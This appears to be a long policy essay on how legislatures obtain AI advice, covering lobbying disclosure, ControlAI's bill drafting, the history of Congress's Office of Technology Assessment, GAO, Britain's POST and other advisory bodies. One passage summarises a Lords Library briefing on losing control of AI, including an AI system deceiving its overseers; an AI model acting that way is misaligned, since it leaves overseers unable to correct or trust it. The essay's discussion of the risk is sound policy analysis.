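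Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. The network opposing stricter rules spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Its money may still buy access, which is most useful to a group that only needs to stop or weaken a bill.

### What disclosure rules leave out

Disclosure rules cover companies' lobbying in Washington much better than they cover a campaign group's briefings in Westminster.

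| Activity | What the rules make public | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress for pay | Clients, lobbyists, subjects and quarterly spending | Which members the lobbyists met |
| Briefing MPs on behalf of one's own organisation | Nothing in Britain's lobbying register, which covers consultants who contact ministers or top officials | The meeting, the documents and the group's funders |
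| Speaking in Parliament | The member's own relevant financial interests | Who helped with the speech |
| Election spending by a super PAC | Donors and spending | The original donor, if a nonprofit passed on the money |
| Issue advertising by a US nonprofit | Some spending | Usually the donors |

Parliament's rule on declaring interests lets listeners take a speaker's outside roles into account. Before making the case for an AI bill in June 2026, Lord Holmes declared that he advised the Crown Estate, the technology company Endava and the law firm Simmons and Simmons (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But a member who gets free research or a draft bill from a campaign group may have no payment to declare.

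sayerji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, a newsletter hostile to ControlAI, complains that the group's website names no funders and that neither Sobel's nor Sanders's press materials mention its work on their bills. The newsletter has had to correct its own claims. ControlAI wrote the British bill but only consulted on the American one, and Sobel did thank the group in the Commons for its "support with the Bill".

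The complaint about ControlAI's funding is fair. Newspapers identified Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a funder, but ControlAI's website did not. Legislators considering a ban on some AI development might want to know that he also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

Legislators often have to trust their advisers on technical questions, so the advisers' interests matter. ControlAI's defenders could reply that it told reporters about its drafting when they asked, and that an argument is no less sound because of who paid for it. The second point holds for arguments that legislators can check themselves.

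Fuller disclosure is possible. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to the research group, with its date and amount, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers can see how much Epoch AI depends on one donor. CFG's *Our funding* also names the Brussels think tank's supporters, but some of them, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, distribute other people's money, so legislators can't tell from their names where the money came from.

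### One-sided advice and industry capture

Briefings from a campaign group are likely to be one-sided. ControlAI's statement presents as fact the claim that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", although experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Campaigners can answer that companies have far more lobbyists, so legislators as a whole still hear the other side. But if groups mostly talk to allied legislators, as Hall and Deardorff expect, each legislator may hear mainly one side even when lobbying overall is balanced.

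Legislators can also come to depend on outsiders for facts and legal text. Small offices often have no other source of analysis, so banning outside help would be a bad solution. A better one would be to have a parliamentary research office check important claims before members rely on them.

Both sides of the AI debate worry about industry capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Companies employ most of the lobbyists, and Anthropic supplied half of the money that Public First's fundraising arm had raised. An established company may welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But companies know things about frontier models that legislators need to learn, and their support can help a good rule pass. Legislators can ask who would find a proposal expensive, and whether the companies supporting it would have to change anything.

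The sayerji newsletter extends the capture argument by suggesting that the Sanders and Casar bill would favour Anthropic over developers that let anyone download and modify their models. But the bill would also stop Anthropic from training its next frontier models during the pause, and Amodei opposes a pause. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is a good reason to disclose his funding, but weak evidence that the bill is meant to help the company.

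### Practices that the evidence supports

Groups should state how certain they are. García Martínez advises briefers to admit when a question is outside their expertise, because parliamentarians constantly meet confident people who want something from them. This advice is based on one campaigner's experience. But AISI acknowledged its uncertainty in its letter to Burnham, and he still relied on the letter, so admitting uncertainty doesn't necessarily make advice useless.

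Think tanks, campaign groups and companies should publish who funds them, with amounts and original donors where possible, and what part they played in drafting any bill. A legislator who learns either from a newspaper may stop trusting the rest of the group's advice. Publishing this information also protects the legislator from accusations of hiding it.

A briefing should include a concrete next step. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "what can I do about it?" A member who can't pass a law alone can still put a question to a minister, sign an amendment or ask a committee to hold an inquiry. Asking the member's office what it needs, as the staff did in Crowley and colleagues' trial in Congress, can help identify that step.

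Finally, groups should include the best case against their proposals. Zelizer's briefing on the badly drafted bill suggests that unfavourable information can improve decisions. Knowing the objections also prepares members for debate. A brief supporting a ban on superintelligence could include Lord Markham's objection that developers could hide their work, then explain how inspectors would look for it.

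## Permanent sources of advice inside parliaments

Campaign groups and companies usually want something from the legislators they advise, so many parliaments also employ their own experts. These experts mostly do technology assessment, the impartial study of a technology's likely effects. Their advice helps legislators judge bills and can change how much legislators need to delegate to better-informed ministers.

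The US Congress pioneered the parliamentary technology assessment office in the 1970s, and several European parliaments copied it. In 1990 the European offices formed a network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), which now has 14 full members and 10 associates. Some members are committees of legislators, some are part of a parliament's staff, and others are independent institutes. The associates include a unit of Congress's audit office and South Korea's National Assembly Futures Institute.

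### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after a decade of complaints that members had to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

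Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, sat on OTA's board and appointed its director. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the minority. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board. From the mid-1980s the office could have up to 143 permanent staff, and it hired contractors for specialist knowledge. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, which set out options for Congress without recommending one.

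The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes how this worked in 1980, when Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives. The markers would let police trace a bomb from its debris, but manufacturers called the idea costly and ineffective. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that the markers could help investigators but had real safety and cost problems. Congress decided against requiring them, as the manufacturers wanted, but members had OTA's findings to rely on and not just the manufacturers' word.

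OTA also helped Congress challenge the executive. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to give more officials lie-detector tests to find out who was leaking secrets. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but couldn't reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress paused the expansion and later used the same findings when it restricted private employers' use of lie-detector tests.

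### Why Congress closed it

Both supporters and critics of OTA said its most common fault was slowness. A full report could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had decided.

Republicans also suspected the office of bias, partly because Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the office's existence. The worst dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme and a weapons laboratory questioned the accuracy of OTA's study of the plan, but three reviewers chosen by OTA's director praised the study and advised against withdrawing it. The argument continued even though both parties had the same number of seats on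 OTA's board.

Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections and promised to cut government, including Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost $21.3 million in its last full year, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill that closed it, said OTA had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with about a third less money. His plan failed, and the office closed in 1995.

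The Congressional Research Service records another criticism that may help explain why so few members fought for OTA. Critics said the office mainly served its own board, which gave it a "very narrow constituency". Ordinary members could read its reports but had no right to request one.

### What replaced it

Congress gradually gave the work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for it. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff at the start and expected to have 175 in 2025. That is more than OTA's permanent staff, though the team also audits federal science programmes.

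GAO has tried to avoid OTA's slowness by offering several kinds of help. Its experts can review a draft bill or help prepare for a hearing in as little as 24 hours. They produce two-page "Spotlights" on new technologies in about three months, and had published 53 by February 2025. They had also completed 32 full assessments since 2019, including two on generative AI in 2024.

The difference in speed matters a great deal for frontier AI. If the cyber tasks AI can complete alone keep doubling in length about every five months, their length will grow during the writing of a report by:

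growth = 2^(*t*/5)

Here *t* is the number of months the report takes.

| Kind of advice | Time to produce | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the office proposed in October 2026 | 14 days | 7% |
| GAO Spotlight | 3 months | 52% |
| Full OTA report | 18 months | About twelvefold |

Some findings stay useful for years. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington could kill up to three million people in the right weather. Members of Congress cited the report in November 2001, after someone had mailed anthrax to the Senate. It was still relevant because anthrax had not changed in the eight years since. A slow study could be just as durable if it covered how to license AI laboratories, but any findings on what the models can do would be out of date by the time it was published.

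GAO began a study of AI and cyberattacks in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to EPTA's database entry *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*. The study covers how AI has changed what attackers can do and what policies might help defenders. GAO has also written a framework for comparing American AI with other countries'. Neither project is mainly about losing control of AI.

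Critics doubt that an audit office can fully replace OTA. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argued that GAO lacked OTA's in-house expertise and offered fewer policy options in its reports, but thought Congress could fix both problems with money and instructions. GAO's latest assessments do offer options, including 11 in a 2023 report on regenerative medicine. GAO's advantage is that Congress is unlikely to abolish it. It has served Congress for more than 100 years, and its audits are useful to whichever party wants to investigate the executive.

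### The attempt to revive OTA for AI

On 29 October 2026 five House members introduced a bill to bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads it, and Jay Obernolte is the only Republican sponsor. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several provisions that respond to the old complaints:

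- Any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have 14 days to respond.
- The board would have to balance formal assessments between the parties' requests as far as practicable, and publish yearly figures.
- Staff would scan for emerging technologies that might matter later.
- The office would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work.

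Allowing every member to make requests is probably the most valuable change, because it would give far more members a reason to defend the office. Requiring an equal number of requests from each party would protect it less. Republicans objected to OTA's conclusions about missile defence, and balanced requests wouldn't prevent another unwelcome conclusion.

The office could also borrow scientists from universities and companies for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge of AI, but also some of the same risks as fellows paid by outside groups. The bill requires measures against conflicts of interest.

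The bill provides no money. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent request at $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's final budget adjusted for inflation. The House approved that amount in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Takano's earlier bills from 2019, 2022 and 2023 did not pass, and this one will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

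Congress may not need a new law to restart the original office, because it never repealed the 1972 act. It could fund the office and appoint a board. The Administrative Conference of the United States, another advisory body, is a precedent. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and it returned in 2009 with $1.5 million. The drawback is that the office would return with its old rules, including the one that let only committee chairs, the board and the director request studies.

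More advice won't help much if nobody in Congress has time to use it. In a 2019 study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a science adviser's office to help committees recruit experts. Hiring AI experts has since become harder because companies can offer pay that Congress can't match. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that company briefings fill the gap in expertise.

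### The British and German offices

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) started with much less than OTA. In the 1980s members of both Houses asked Margaret Thatcher's government to pay for it, and the government told them to show that it was needed first. They raised money through a charity and opened the office in 1989. Parliament took over the funding in 1992 and made POST permanent in 2000, after the office had spent 11 years building support among the people who would have to pay for it.

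Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990. The Bundestag pays a research institute, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to run the office under a contract renewed every few years.

| | Britain's POST | Germany's office |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks topics | POST's head and authors, sometimes after consulting members and the board | The Bundestag's research committee, from proposals by committees and party groups |
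| Who does the work | Eight science advisers, helped by visiting PhD students and academics | The institute's researchers, who also commission outside studies |
| Who checks it | Outside experts review each briefing | The committee accepts a report before the Bundestag publishes it |
| Usual product | A short briefing for all members | A long report for the committee that wanted it |

German legislators are more likely to want the reports they get, because they chose the subjects. But a governing majority could keep an awkward subject off the list, so the committee tries to agree on subjects across parties. POST's staff can choose a subject before any politician is interested in it, which is useful for long-term dangers as long as the staff use this freedom.

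The German office published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release, with particular attention to schools and universities. POST published a general explainer on AI in December 2023 and a glossary the next month. It has more recently covered AI's effect on jobs and working conditions, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, a notice on w4mp, a website for MPs' staff. W4mp's catalogue of POST work also includes "rapid responses", short articles on fast-moving research such as work on infectious diseases, a format that would also suit an AI incident.

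In January 2026, the most directly useful paper on long-term AI security came from a different service, the House of Lords Library. It was a 15-minute briefing for Lord Fairfax's debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. It explained how people might lose control gradually, by trusting automated decisions too much, or suddenly, if an AI system deceived its overseers. The Library took its basic definition of AI from POST's explainer, which was by then two years old.

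The briefing shows what impartial staff can add to a campaign group's material. When the Library printed the MI5 warning that Fairfax had quoted, it included the caveat, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". It set out ControlAI's proposed ban alongside recommendations from the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND, an American research organisation that the government had commissioned to study loss of control. It also reminded peers that the government had said in January 2025 that it intended to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. Lord Holmes asked for this in June 2026, though he could have learned of the government's statement elsewhere.

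But the briefing was soon out of date. The Library wrote that experts agreed AI systems couldn't yet undermine human control, which was a fair summary of the international report it cited. About six months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A service that writes only when a debate is due has little reason to correct its earlier briefings.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament assigns long-term thinking to its own members, through the Committee for the Future. It set up the committee in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. The committee's seventeen members come from all the larger parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also chooses subjects of its own and carries out technology assessments.

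The committee normally handles no bills, so the parties have less to fight over and members are freer to think beyond the next election. But members also have little to bargain with, since a minister who ignores the committee doesn't risk losing a vote. The government's duty to produce a report is probably the strongest part of the arrangement, because it makes ministers put their long-term plans in writing even when no crisis requires it. A similar duty for frontier AI could require the government to report each year on what the most capable systems can do and which powers it still lacks.

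Chile, Lithuania and Uruguay have since created committees for the future. Rodrigo Goñi Romero, who advised small countries to go slowly on AI laws, has led Uruguay's. Members of the Chilean Senate's committee went further than the Finnish model by proposing a constitutional amendment to protect brain activity and the data taken from it. Chile adopted it in 2021, before the technology to read people's thoughts was in wide use. The case shows that such a committee can get a precautionary law passed. However, few Chilean companies stood to lose money from the amendment, whereas limits on frontier AI would have powerful opponents.

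### A temporary commission

Congress tried a different model in 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence act. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the others. The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

The commission's greatest strength was writing for a particular bill. The commissioners sent Congress proposals while they were still working, often with draft legal text, and several of the proposals went into the defence act that became law in January 2021. The commissioners also had security clearances, so they could discuss military uses of AI that POST's writers would never see.

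The commission's weak point was its lack of independence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and other members held senior jobs at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology well, but their companies stood to gain from the government spending they recommended. The commission kept most of its work private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled that open-records and open-meetings laws applied to it. Congress had also asked it how to advance AI for national security, so it focused more on competition with China than on the risk of losing control of AI.

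How many of the commission's recommendations became law depends on what qualifies. For example, the commission proposed a 40% tax credit for building chip factories, and Congress passed a 25% credit in 2022. A strict count would exclude this, while a looser one would include it even though chip makers and many members of Congress also wanted the policy.

After the commission closed, Schmidt funded a private organisation to continue its work, which can publish advice but has no mandate from Congress. Congress used the same model in December 2021 to create a commission on biotechnology. A new AI commission could be useful for a single difficult question, such as how to license frontier developers. It would be poorly suited to watching for dangers that take years to appear, because it would probably close first.

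### Proposals for a select committee on AI

Two Democratic senators have asked for a Senate committee devoted to AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to both parties' leaders on 9 September 2026, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico followed on 24 September. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that Luján cited the summer's cyber incidents and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. He wants it to hold hearings and coordinate the work of existing committees, because AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". The letter didn't specify who would sit on the committee or what powers it would have.

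Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee of both houses. That idea lost some momentum on 1 December, when Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not taken a position on a joint committee, according to Lau and colleagues. Some incoming House chairs are also resisting a special panel.

A committee on AI could demand secret documents and question company leaders under oath more effectively than any advisory office could. Its members would still need expert staff and enough time on the committee to learn the subject. The US House and Senate intelligence committees lost experienced members to term limits, a mistake the new committee could easily avoid by having no such limits.

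A committee's members also have election campaigns to pay for. House Democrats have a five-member commission on AI. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that its members received unusually large support from AI-linked political groups, executives and investors. Truthout is a critic of the industry. The donations don't prove that the members changed their views, but they make it risky for Congress to rely on a political committee alone for facts about the companies.

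### Independence, speed, secrets and staying power

| Institution | Independence | Speed | Access to secrets | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Fairly high, though Republicans doubted it | Slow | Good: agencies had to supply information | Poor: one election ended it |
| GAO's science team | High | From a day to many months | Good for government records | High |
| POST | High | Fast for short articles | Low | High since 2000 |
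| Germany's office | High, but the committee controls topics | Usually slow | Low | Good, subject to renewal of the contract |
| Finland's committee | Mixed: politicians from several parties | Slow | Limited | High |
| National Security Commission on AI | Mixed: several members from industry | Under three years, with earlier proposals | High | None, by design |
| A select committee on AI | Low to mixed: politicians | Fast | High, with subpoenas | Depends on party leaders |

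None of these bodies combines high independence with good access to AI companies' secrets. OTA's powers would have come closest. Executive agencies had to answer its requests, and its board could issue subpoenas. But the 1972 act forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities. Unless Congress lifts that ban, a revived OTA couldn't test an unreleased model itself. It would depend on results from companies or from the executive's testing centre, which the White House has already stopped from publishing its assessments.

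Congress could give the office the right to see those results, including unpublished ones. The office would then have the same problem with secrecy as the intelligence committees, but it could still publish its conclusions, for example that a company's safety tests were too weak to support its claims.

### Why influence is hard to measure

The influence of good technology assessment on legislation is hard to trace. OTA described options and let Congress choose, so there are no recommendations to compare with statutes. On explosives, Congress might have sided with the manufacturers even without a report. The lie-detector case is stronger evidence of OTA's influence, because members paused a policy the administration wanted while they considered OTA's evidence, and used the findings again in a later law.

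Asking users how useful an advisory office is can be easier, but the answers can mislead. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of respondents called the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) "very" useful and none called it "not useful", according to The New Republic. Congress closed it five years later. The staff may have been right about OTA's quality, but the survey couldn't show whether members would defend its budget. People who used OTA were also more likely to have an opinion of it.

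GAO's figures have a similar limit. The number of reports and consultations measures how much work its experts do, and GAO says it has responded to every request from Congress on science and technology. Neither fact shows that a member understood an issue better afterwards or dropped a bad idea. For example, no record will show that a member quietly abandoned a bill after a phone call to GAO.

The proposed 14-day service would allow a randomized test of whether full briefings make a difference. If the advisory office received more requests than it could answer in detail, it could choose at random which members' offices got a full briefing and which got a short reply. Researchers could then compare what the two groups did with their draft bills, and whether they could correctly describe the evidence a few months later. Members might object to getting the shorter reply, but a short-staffed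 advisory office has to ration its help anyway.
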